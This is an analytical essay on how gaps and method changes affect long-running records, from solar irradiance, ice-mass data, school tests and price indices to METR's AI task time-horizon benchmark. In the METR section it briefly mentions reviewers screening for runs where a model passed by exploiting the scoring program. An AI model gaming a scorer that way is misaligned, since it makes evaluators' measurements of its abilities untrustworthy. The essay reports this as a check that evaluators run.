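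Changes in the Sun cancel within each bracket because both instruments measure the same sunlight. But if the bridge's sensitivity changes during the gap, the offset is wrong by the same amount, and so is every later reading in the joined record. The record shows a false rise if the bridge starts to read too high, and hides a real rise if it starts to read too low.

Richard Willson, who led the ACRIM experiments, used Nimbus-7 to bridge the gap. Willson and Mordvinov (2003), in *Secular total solar irradiance trend during solar cycles 21–23*, found that irradiance at the quiet points of the solar cycle had risen by 0.05% per decade. Fröhlich and Lean, in *The Sun's total irradiance* (1998), had found similar levels at the quiet points of 1986 and 1996, and rejected an earlier claim by Willson of a rise of about 0.04% between the two. They had compared Nimbus-7 with ERBS and corrected the Nimbus-7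 readings for what they took to be upward jumps in its sensitivity during the gap. Willson and Mordvinov replied that the error was in the ERBS readings, because they thought ERBS had lost sensitivity when it was first exposed to the strong ultraviolet light of an active Sun.

A few hundredths of a percent mattered a good deal for explanations of global warming. A rise of 0.05% is about 0.7 watts per square metre of direct sunlight, or about 0.12 when spread over the whole globe, with about 30% reflected back to space. The CO2 added to the air between 1986 and 1996 contributed about 0.23 watts per square metre, by the standard formula for its warming effect. The Sun's estimated contribution over that decade was therefore either zero or about half that of CO2, depending on the choice of bridge.

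Scafetta and Willson (2009) later looked for evidence outside the satellite records, using a model that estimates irradiance from the Sun's magnetic field, and found that it supported the ACRIM version. Krivova, Solanki and Wenzler, whose group had built the model, replied in *ACRIM-gap and total solar irradiance revisited* (2009) that Scafetta and Willson had used a variant meant for reconstructing centuries. The variant that is more accurate for recent decades uses detailed magnetic maps of the Sun, and it showed no increase in irradiance from 1986 to 1996. In 2017 Dudok de Wit and colleagues combined the satellite records statistically, weighting each instrument by its estimated errors. Their result agreed best with Fröhlich and Lean's version, but they left open which corrections to apply to the original readings.

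Most of the evidence now favours no significant trend, but it is not quite conclusive. The magnetic models assume that surface magnetism causes nearly all the variation in irradiance, so they could miss a trend with another cause. More than 30 years of later measurements have not settled what happened between 1989 and 1991, because none of them can show how Nimbus-7 and ERBS were performing at the time.

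Solar scientists have since worked to avoid a repeat. In 2011 a failed launch destroyed the Glory satellite, which carried the replacement for an ageing instrument on the SORCE satellite. NASA and its partners put a spare instrument into orbit in November 2013. SORCE's battery had largely failed by then, but controllers revived the satellite for about a week that December so that the old and new instruments could measure the Sun at the same time.

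### Eleven months without gravity data

The GRACE mission also had a gap between instruments, but the outcome was much better. From 2002, its two satellites followed each other around the Earth, and scientists used tiny changes in the distance between them to map the planet's gravity every month. Because ice and water have mass, the maps show how much ice Greenland and Antarctica are losing. Readings ended in mid-2017 as the satellites' batteries failed, and the successor mission, GRACE-FO, started about eleven months later.

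Velicogna and colleagues (2020), in *Continuity of Ice Sheet Mass Loss in Greenland and Antarctica*, tested whether GRACE and GRACE-FO gave compatible results. They used snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea to estimate the ice sheets' gains and losses independently of the satellites. Those estimates matched GRACE's measurements before the gap and GRACE-FO's after it, for whole ice sheets and for regions within them, so the team could use them to fill in the missing months. GRACE-FO then recorded a loss of about 600 billion tonnes from Greenland in the summer of 2019.

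Ice researchers were lucky to have an independent method that measured the same quantity. People who used GRACE to track groundwater in a single river basin had no substitute nearly as good, because the other satellites in orbit during the gap measured gravity at a much coarser resolution.

### Missing buoys during an El Niño forecast

A record can also fail gradually. After the severe El Niño of 1982–83 surprised forecasters, the United States and its partners moored about 70 buoys across the tropical Pacific to measure winds and upper-ocean temperatures. The buoys need regular visits by ship. In 2012 NOAA retired the ship that made most of these visits, and by early 2014 the American part of the array was returning only about 40% of its data. More ship time restored most of the data within the year.

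This case comes closest to what the strong form of the thesis predicts. El Niño develops over months, so a forecaster in the spring of 2014 needed that spring's readings, and later repairs to the buoys could not recover them. Several forecasting centres expected an El Niño in 2014, some of them a strong one, but it largely failed to appear that year. *Exceptionally strong easterly wind burst stalling El Niño of 2014* (Hu and Fedorov, 2016) attributes this to winds that arose in the summer, after the forecasts. Spring readings from the missing buoys would probably not have revealed those winds. Satellites and drifting floats also continued to cover the region, which reduced the loss of data and makes its effect on the forecasts hard to isolate.

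### Plankton on silk and air in tanks

The Continuous Plankton Recorder is a metal box that merchant ships tow. A moving band of silk inside it catches plankton, which biologists later count under a microscope. Alister Hardy's survey began regular tows in 1931, stopped for the Second World War and resumed afterwards with much the same device.

In the late 1980s Britain's Natural Environment Research Council moved to close the survey. Funders from several countries kept it running, and a new charity, the Sir Alister Hardy Foundation for Ocean Science, took it over in 1990. The North Sea's ecosystem was changing abruptly at about that time, so closing the survey would have left biologists with a long record of the sea before the change and very little after it. Beaugrand, Reid and colleagues (2002) later used the survey to show that warm-water plankton in the eastern North Atlantic had moved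 more than 10 degrees of latitude north in four decades.

The survey also stored its samples, which researchers later used to study microplastics, a subject Hardy had never asked about. In *Lost at Sea: Where Is All the Plastic?*, Thompson and colleagues (2004) examined samples collected since the 1960s and found significantly more microscopic plastic in those from the 1980s and 1990s than in those from earlier decades. No one was measuring microplastics in the 1960s, so the stored silk was the only source for this series.

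Since 1978 Australian researchers have filled tanks with clean air at Cape Grim in Tasmania and stored them for later analysis. In *Nitrogen trifluoride in the global atmosphere*, Weiss and colleagues (2008) used tanks from Cape Grim and California to measure nitrogen trifluoride, a greenhouse gas used by electronics manufacturers. Its concentration had risen from about 0.02 parts per trillion in 1978 to 0.45 in 2008, and was growing by about 11% a year. The stored air let the team reconstruct a thirty-year trend even though nobody had taken a reading in the first twenty-odd years.

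Filling a gap from an archive works only if the samples have not changed in storage. Many industrial gases are stable in a steel tank, but the drift in Keeling's reference cylinders shows that CO2 needs more care. The archive must also contain the right material. Tanks filled every few months can show a trend over decades, but not the daily winds over the Pacific in June 2014.

### Why some records recovered

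An interruption does more damage when the uncertainty in joining the records on either side is large compared with the change people want to detect. Its length is a poor guide. The solar record lost about two years and the gravity record about one, but the solar gap led to decades of dispute, while the gravity gap led to hardly any dispute about the ice sheets. For the Sun, the uncertainty was about as large as the change. For Greenland, the annual ice loss was far larger than any likely mismatch between the two gravity missions. At Mauna Loa, the daily averages were precise to within 0.1 ppm of the laboratory's standards, while CO2 rose by about 0.8 ppm a year.

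AI evaluators are in a fairly good position by this measure. Time horizons that double every four months grow eightfold in a year, so even the typical error from linking two tests through a single model, a factor of about 1.6, would leave the growth clear, though its rate would be less certain. Evaluators who want to know whether the doubling time has lengthened from four months to five are closer to the position of the solar scientists, because the change they are looking for is small compared with the linking error.

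AI changes much faster than most of these quantities. The ocean conditions that the Pacific buoys measure come closest to its pace. AI evaluators can often fill gaps in their records later by testing older models, but scientists cannot recover a missed measurement of sunlight from 1990.

None of these records supports the claim that a gap alone ruins a long-run trend when the measurement scale is intact. The doubt about the 1960s slowdown at Mauna Loa comes closest, but a second instrument in the northern hemisphere would have resolved much of that doubt.

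### The interruptions that people remember

These cases are a biased sample of interrupted records. Scientists write about the Keeling curve because it survived and became famous, and many of the accounts come from people who fought to save the programmes and still need money for them. Accounts can even leave out a gap that was later repaired. *Keeling Curve Lessons* first describes the programme as continuing "without interruption" since the late 1950s, and only later mentions the 1964 shutdown.

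Researchers write few papers about budget cuts that did no harm, so the famous cases make interruptions look more harmful than they usually are. The Scientific American article about Ralph Keeling's shrinking budget also reported that NOAA had stopped monitoring at ten other sites, few of which are known outside the field. If the remaining stations made up for the lost data, the savings were sensible and nobody had a reason to write a history of the closures.

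The bias can also work in the opposite direction. Some series ended before anyone learned what they would have shown, and researchers cannot write a paper about a plankton shift that went unrecorded. The Mauna Loa record was only six years old in 1964, and if it had ended then, few people would now count it as a great loss. Political attention also matters, because a programme that can attract help from politicians is more likely to have its history written. Mulkey (2026), in *One federal research network got a reprieve. Others may not*, describes Congress rescuing an ocean research network while the fate of other programmes remained uncertain.

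A fairer test would start from a list of every station running in some past year, including the obscure ones, and follow them all. Researchers could then remove a surviving station's readings from the global average, see how much the average changed, and use the result to estimate how valuable the closed stations had been.

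## Official statistics and school tests that missed a reading or changed method

Carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light today just as it did in 1958, so researchers at Mauna Loa can keep basing their measurements on that property. People who run school tests and price indices have a harder job because they must keep updating their questions or baskets of goods. In 1970, for example, the mathematics objectives for American 17-year-olds included "slide rule computation" (Haertel, 2016, *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments*). AI benchmarks go out of date in the same way, but faster.

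### An implausible fall in reading scores

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) has tested national samples of American students since 1969. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell sharply among 9- and 17-year-olds but rose slightly among 13-year-olds. NAEP's director called the falls "unbelievable". Rothman (1988) reported in *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* that scores in the other subjects looked normal, and that neither test publishers nor state officials had seen a similar drop in reading. Investigators considered whether the Challenger space shuttle explosion, which happened on a day of testing, had upset the students.

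The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which ran the assessment under contract, investigated first. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. The remaining possible explanation was the changes ETS had made to the test since 1984, but the team could not estimate their effect from the existing data.

The Education Department also appointed a panel, led by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. The panel noted that students took the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 test and answered more background questions. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high. One member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the fall was real and that a shift away from phonics might have hurt weaker readers. Haertel said there might be reasons to expect some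 decline, but he did not think curriculum could explain much of it. "Changes in curriculum just don't happen that fast," he said, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*.

### Separating the test from the students

Officials settled most of the argument in 1988 by giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to comparable students. Any difference in average scores between the versions therefore had to come from the test.

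Some invented scores show the method. Suppose the average was 290 in 1984 and 280 in 1986, and that in 1988 students average 290 on the 1984 version and 283 on the 1986 version. The newer format lowers scores by 7 points, so the 1986 average would have been 287 on the 1984 version. The format change therefore explains 7 of the 10 lost points. The other 3 came from weaker student performance, which had recovered by 1988.

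The real results followed this pattern. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, concluded that reading had slipped slightly at all three ages and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reports that they blamed most of the apparent fall on ETS changing where the 1984 questions appeared in the booklets and which others surrounded them. The team advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure." A dip that reverses within two years fits badly with Chall's explanation, although the team admitted that it did not fully understand the results.

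Officials left the 1986 results out of the trend. The series therefore had a gap instead of a break in scale, and the 1984 and 1988 results could still be compared.

An AI evaluator who keeps every task but changes the prompt, the time limit or the software that lets a model use tools runs the same risk as ETS. But the evaluator can retest an old model, whereas ETS could not retest the students of 1986 and had to assume that the format mattered as much in 1988 as in 1986.

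### One test frozen and one renewed

ETS began running old and new procedures side by side in 1984. According to Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, the main test and the long-term trend test became fully separate in the aftermath of the anomaly. The main test follows the curriculum, and its content changed so much around 1990 that it needed new scales. The long-term trend test kept the same questions and procedures through the 1990s, and its scores go back to the early 1970s.

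The questions in NAEP's science trend test stayed the same, but what they measured changed. Kolen describes a question about acid rain that became easier between 1978 and 1988, presumably because the subject was in the news, not because students knew more science. AI benchmarks have a similar problem when their questions leak into training data. By 2004 the science questions were so dated that NAEP's governing board suspended that part of the trend test. Albert Beaton had foreseen the difficulty. Haertel points out that immediately after stating the maxim, Beaton called its precise implementation "impossible in actual practice".

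When officials modernised NAEP's trend test in 2004, they ran the old and new versions together. The average reading score of 9-year-olds was 219 on the old version and 216 on the new one. But the difference was 7 points at the 10th percentile and 1 point at the 90th, largely because the new procedures excluded fewer students with disabilities. Subtracting 3 points from every old score would have been wrong at both percentiles, so officials reported both results and began a new trend line.

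The board has also postponed the frozen test, mainly to save money. A 2002 law requires the government to continue the test, but the board sets the schedule, and it moved the 2016 round to 2020 and then to 2024. The board later restored the 2020 date, and 9- and 13-year-olds took the test shortly before the pandemic closed schools. The average mathematics score of 13-year-olds was 285 in 2012, 280 in 2020 and 271 in 2023. Without the 2020 reading, the test would have shown a single fall of 14 points, and people might have blamed all of it on the pandemic, although the main test, which ran in 2019, would have limited that mistake.

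In February 2025 the Education Department cancelled that spring's trend test for 17-year-olds, which would have been their first since 2012.

### Joining versions through shared questions

Testers who replace some of their questions can link the old and new versions through the ones they keep. Suppose last year's students got 60% right on the shared questions and 60% on the questions the testers then retired. This year's students get 64% on the shared questions and 55% on the replacements. The shared questions show that students improved by 4 points. Scores on the replacements were still 5 points lower than on the retired questions, so the replacements are probably about 9 points harder. Without the shared questions, that 5-point drop would have suggested that students got worse.

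NAEP links its tests using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students together. Some of the models that join AI benchmarks are related to it. The link depends on the shared questions keeping the same difficulty, and there may be few of them. For 17-year-olds' reading, NAEP relied on 53 shared questions in 1984 and 87 in 1988.

After the anomaly, NAEP became more careful about context. NAEP's *Context Effects* explains that questions now stay in fixed blocks. NAEP also prefers to link versions of a test by giving them to equivalent random samples of students. This method does not require a question to work the same way in both versions.

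### Chain-linking a price index

The US Consumer Price Index (CPI) tracks the cost of a basket of goods and services. Shopping habits change, so statisticians update the basket and join the old and new results by chain-linking. They price both baskets in the same period, then use only the percentage change within each basket. In this invented example, the new basket takes over in Year 2.

| | Old basket | New basket | Chained index |
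|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $100 | not priced | 100 |
| Year 2 | $104 | $130 | 104 |
| Year 3 | not priced | $133.90 | 107.12 |

The old basket rose by 4% and the new one by 3%, so the index is 100 × 1.04 × 1.03 = 107.12. The jump from $104 to $130 does not count as inflation because the two baskets contain different items.

An error in any link affects every later level of the index. If ten links each have an independent error of 0.5%, the typical error after all ten is √10 × 0.5%, or 1.6%. If every link is 0.5% too high, the index ends up 5.1% too high. Haertel warns that linking errors also accumulate in NAEP, making comparisons over long periods less accurate.

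Price statistics have a well-known bias. When shoppers move from a store that charges $10 for an item to one that charges $8, chain-linking can treat the $2 gap as a difference in quality, so the index misses the saving. Shoppers seldom move the other way for the same item, so the errors do not cancel.

In the earlier calculations for AI tests, linking two tests through three common models had an error of about 0.41 doublings. Four such links would have a combined random error of 0.82 doublings, a factor of about 1.8. That is small compared with the nearly 14 doublings that occur in eight years at a seven-month doubling time. But if each link overstated progress by 0.41 doublings, a true doubling time of seven months would be measured as about 6.3 months.

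*NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) favours small, continual revisions of a test's content. Successive versions then share many questions, which makes each link between them more precise, but the trend depends on more links.

### The missing October of 2025

The US government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 left a gap in otherwise unbroken series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collected no survey prices for October and has no unemployment rate for that month. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, called the missing values unprecedented.

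BLS could recover the payroll figures because companies can supply them later. But Erika McEntarfer, a former head of BLS, explained in Fortune (2025) that the household survey behind the unemployment rate could not be run retrospectively. So the September figures were the last full reading of the labour market that the Federal Reserve would have before its interest-rate meeting in December.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* describes a rule called carry-forward. BLS normally estimates a missing price from similar items in the same month, but it had no survey prices for October, so its system used the last price collected. BLS worried that people might see an improvised alternative as manipulation, and President Trump had fired its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, that year after a disappointing jobs report.

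Carry-forward caused little lasting error for most goods, because November's prices replaced the September ones, but it kept the rent index too low until April 2026. BLS surveys each group of homes every six months and takes the sixth root of the change to get a monthly rate. The October group kept its April 2025 rents, so the index showed no rent increase in October. When BLS surveyed the group again in April 2026, the calculation spread twelve months of growth over six, and the rent index rose 0.49%, after rising 0.16% in March.

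Other ways of filling in the missing data would have made annual rent inflation 0.25 to 0.55 percentage points higher from October to March. All of them led to almost the same level in April. The annual rates for November 2026 to March 2027 should be too high, because they compare sound readings with levels that were too low. There was no annual inflation rate for October 2026, as Cameron (2026) noted in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, because there was no reading from a year earlier to compare with.

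The unemployment series recovered faster. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, a change in the unemployment rate had to reach 0.26 percentage points in November to be statistically significant, up from 0.21 in September. The threshold rose partly because the response rate fell to a record low of 64.0%, and partly because the November change compared readings two months apart, which share only half their households instead of the usual three-quarters. BLS had also altered its weighting, but the effect was negligible by December. With no October reading, BLS still could not produce a fourth-quarter estimate, and its 2025 annual averages use eleven months.

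The shutdown also interrupted the survey of household spending that the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses to weight the basket, so the gap affects the price indices for 2027. *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys*, a BLS paper, records the advice of two expert panels. One unanimously recommended that BLS, with its limited resources, prioritize future operations and continuity over marginal gains in accuracy. The other suggested giving households their spending diaries well in advance, with instructions to fill them in for a particular week, in case of another interruption.

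## The record of AI task time horizons

In its first twenty months, METR's time-horizon series went through a change of tasks, a corrected error, saturation and more than six months without a new reading. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt has likened the chart to the Keeling curve, the long-running record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Nguyen and Fithian mention this comparison and point out that the Keeling curve tracks a physical quantity, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that people can criticise and improve. Most of the problems with the series, and most of the fixes, came from how METR makes that estimate.

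### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR starts with tasks that a program can score as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The set it used for most of 2026 had 228 tasks. The shortest takes a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR then pays skilled contractors, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks, and records how long they take. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate. The contractors start each task without knowing the project, so METR treats a two-hour task as one that a new hire could do in two hours and that someone familiar with the project might do faster.

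The AI model then attempts the same tasks through a scaffold, software that gives it tools and carries the work from one step to the next. METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six to eight times on each of the others. Reviewers look for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the scoring program. Because METR chooses a scaffold to suit each model, part of the test setup can change from one measurement to the next, much as the booklets changed in the 1986 reading test. METR does this to find out what each model can do at its best, but some of the growth on the chart may come from better scaffolds.

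METR turns the passes and failures into a curve. For a task of length t, the model's chance of success is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h and β are two numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. When t equals h the chance is one half, whatever β is, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives

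80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. It uses the model's release date only to place the result on the chart, not to calculate it, so the method does not force the points into a line.

For example, METR added GPT-5 in August 2025 with time horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio of 25 to 137 minutes is 0.18, so β is about 0.82. The curve then gives GPT-5 an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

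An AI system's chance of success can vary widely between tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running the same task more often therefore adds little information, and METR would learn more by spending the money on new tasks.

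The 80% horizon is a less independent check on the 50% horizon than it appears, because both are calculated from the same two numbers. As a result, a model that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a January note on the measure's limitations.

### Seven months, then about four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* announced the series in March 2025. It reported that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, which justifies using human time as the scale. The headline figure, now mainly of historical interest, was a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth a year.

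According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. By the end of 2025, the best model had a horizon of about five hours. In January 2026, METR released version 1.1 of the test, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from about 165 days to about 131.

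The measured growth rate rose by about a quarter, from 2.2 doublings a year to 2.8. Newer models cannot explain much of this rise, because METR logged no additions between 19 December 2025 and 3 February 2026. The new tasks stretched the scale by moving the existing models' measured time horizons further apart, which no constant offset can correct. METR described the change as the same methodology with a larger set of tasks.

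METR also calculated version 1.1 horizons for older models, back to GPT-4 and earlier, and left the version 1.0 figures on its page, so anyone can see how much of the faster trend came from the change of tasks. If METR had instead used version 1.1 only from its next model onward, after shifting the old readings to match at one point, the chart would have shown AI speeding up in early 2026, and part of that speedup would have come from the new tasks.

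The choice of starting date matters about as much. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay on the same release, summarises the trend as tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold growth a year means a doubling time of 110 days. Reported doubling times of 131 and 110 days may come from the same measurements with different early years left out.

### An error in the curve fitting

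On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The software had been subtracting a penalty, the square of β, from the score it was maximising. Steep curves have a large β, so the penalty made every curve a little too shallow. Statisticians call this regularization and often use it to avoid fitting noise, but there was no good reason for it here.

A small difference in steepness can change the horizon a lot. If a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 5 hours 40 minutes when β is 0.8 and 16 hours when β is 0.5. Only results on longer tasks can show which curve is right. Strong models had few long tasks to attempt, so the error lengthened their horizons most. Correcting it cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

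Because METR had kept the result of every run, it could make the correction by repeating only the last step of the calculation, without testing any model again. The correction changed the whole series at once, so it left no break between the readings before March and those after.

The corrected figure for Opus 4.6 is still very uncertain. METR tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve, and the reasonable ones gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. When an analyst changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its performance had improved. This happens because the formula gives failure on a very easy task almost no probability. When a strong model does fail one, the whole fitted curve becomes flatter, which moves the 50% point towards longer tasks.

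A handful of tasks can have a similar effect. About 15% of the set is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from four machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0 and 50% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 86 and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of problem, and that a few such problems strongly affect the estimate when long tasks are scarce.

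Cotra's 95% interval for the corrected reading, 5.3 to 66 hours, accounts for chance in which tasks are in the set. Its ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or more than a year of progress at a doubling time of four months.

### Six months without a reading

On 2 April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

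The May estimate for Claude Mythos was still the last entry in METR's log in August, and Nguyen and Fithian still described the chart as ending there in October. METR published the next estimate on 20 November, so the series seems to have gone 196 days, or about six and a half months, without a new one. The longest previous gap was 72 days, from 16 April to 27 June 2025, and gaps were usually shorter than two months.

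With more staff, METR could have measured the models it had skipped, such as Grok 4.3. But by May, more money would not have produced a trustworthy measurement of the strongest models, because they were nearly beyond the range of METR's tests, which had too few long tasks.

METR kept evaluating models during those months by other means. Its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2* gives METR's conclusions as of 23 September, based on access to the model and information supplied by Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR judged Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", largely because it did well on a single task, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was not certain. These judgments matter most to someone assessing the risk of a release, and neither can be read directly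 from a time horizon. But "a substantial step" is not a measurement in hours, so it cannot be added to a chart of time horizons. For part of 2026, METR was in effect in the position of an evaluator without enough money for both kinds of work, and it continued the one-off evaluations while the time-horizon series was on hold.

### The update of November 2026

METR moved to a new set of tasks, TH2, with Kinniment and colleagues' report of 20 November. Some of these tasks should take people far longer than any in the old set. Faisal (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

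The November result, a doubling time of 3.6 months, looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than a speed-up. It is about 110 days, only 16% shorter than the 131 days METR estimated in January for the period since 2023. January's change of tasks had shortened the estimate by 20%, with hardly any new models. Press reports in April were already giving a doubling time of three to four months.

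It is also hard to tell whether the pace changed during the gap. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons should have doubled about 1.8 times between May and November, or grown about three and a half fold. The uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone spanned twice as many doublings. A forecaster who wants to know whether progress stalled in June and surged in September needs better readings for the models of early 2026 and readings for the models released in between. METR could get these by running both groups of models on the longer tasks.

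Joining new tasks to old ones should be easier for METR than it was for the people who run school tests, because METR labels every task in units of human time. Once the human time for a task is known to be 40 hours, the task has a place on the scale, and in principle there is no offset to estimate. Yet the tasks in Version 1.1 changed the growth rate even though they used the same units as the old ones. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, treats the resulting horizons as summaries of a particular benchmark that depend on the kind of task and on the people who set the human times. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at quite different absolute levels.

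The best safeguard is to run the same models, including weak ones, on both sets of tasks. The human times are another risk, because Newsroom America describes the lengths of the new tasks as estimates, and METR's earlier estimates were often wrong by a factor of two or more. If the estimates for week-long tasks average double the true times, the horizons at the top of the chart will also be about twice as long as they should be, and the trend will appear to include an extra doubling.

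The update also covered work that calls for judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and long-time sceptic of rapid-progress forecasts, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

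Those results limit what a forecaster can infer from the main trend. Companies train models heavily on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and most tasks in METR's series can be checked the same way. METR had found earlier that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. A doubling time of 3.6 months does not directly measure how fast models are improving at choosing a research direction.

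The evaluation-design task cannot yet show a trend. If no model produces anything useful, the test fails to separate weaker models from stronger ones, just as it would if every model scored near the maximum. The task could still become valuable if METR repeats it with the same instructions and scoring rules, which would take little effort. The first useful design would be hard to interpret without a record of earlier attempts that produced none.

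### Whether equal distances on the chart mean equal progress

Nguyen and Fithian used the version 1.1 data to test whether every doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress, as the straight line on METR's chart can lead people to assume. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of its length. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this linear relationship with a flexible curve, the same for all 26 systems, that could rise faster at some task lengths than at others. The fuller of their two models also allows a task to be harder or easier than others of the same length.

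To check whether the extra flexibility helped, they held out a fifth of the task families at a time, fitted the models to the rest, and predicted the held-out results. Their models beat the straight line on all twelve accuracy measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was too small to be sure of.

Most of the gain came from GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which fall in the flat stretch of the curve between about 2 and 30 minutes. Some of the corrected horizons in this range fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Two systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes look almost two doublings apart on the chart, but the stronger one is only slightly more likely to succeed at a task of any given length. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

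This seems to be a problem for any trend that starts in 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, but another of Nguyen and Fithian's results is more reassuring. They also estimated each system's ability as a plain number, based on its pattern of passes and failures. After rescaling, these abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. Because METR's straight line does not account for the flat stretch, the published figures behave like ability scores expressed in hours.

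This partly reassures a forecaster, because it means the steady growth on the chart is growth in something the tasks measure fairly consistently. The hours are less trustworthy, at least at the lower end. But Lewis would object that an ability score isn't guaranteed to have equal units either, since its unit depends on which tasks METR included.

Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that tasks longer than those in version 1.1 may not follow the same line, and that the curve might become flat or steep again. A flat stretch between 30 and 100 hours, for example, would appear on the chart as a burst of progress. METR's usual fit would not detect the flat stretch because it assumes a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian's test would detect it once enough models have attempted the new, longer tasks. Researchers should repeat that test on the November data before drawing strong conclusions from a bend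 in the trend.

### Errors in the human times

METR treats the length of each task as a known number, though it may rest on one or two people's attempts or on a guess. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this in the reanalysis of 29 November, the intervals around the horizons became 14% wider. The doubling time stayed within 10% of the original estimate, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. At the November pace, that is a little over four months of progress, so a milestone date estimated from the chart could be wrong by that much in either direction.

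There is disagreement about whether METR's time horizons are too low or too high. METR estimates task lengths from successful human attempts only. If four people try a task and one finishes it in three hours, the task would probably take a typical person longer than that, which is why the horizons rose when ErnestScribbler counted the failures. But METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions suggests the horizons are too high, because when estimates of task length are noisy, the longest ones tend to be overestimates. A rough correction would cut the horizons of the strongest models by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no change to a cut of 60%.

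The downward correction matters more for a trend because it affects strong models much more than weak ones. Even so, its effect on the doubling time is limited. If the latest horizon should be 30% lower and the earliest is right, a doubling time that appears to be 4 months over two years is really about 4.4 months.

ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, a bias that might do more harm. Suppose the people who did the 16-hour tasks work twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The long tasks would then take the slower group 32 hours. A model that went from a one-hour horizon to a "16-hour" one in 16 months would have made five doublings instead of four, and the true doubling time would be 3.2 months instead of 4. An analyst would need to know who attempted each task to check for this bias, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for that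 information.

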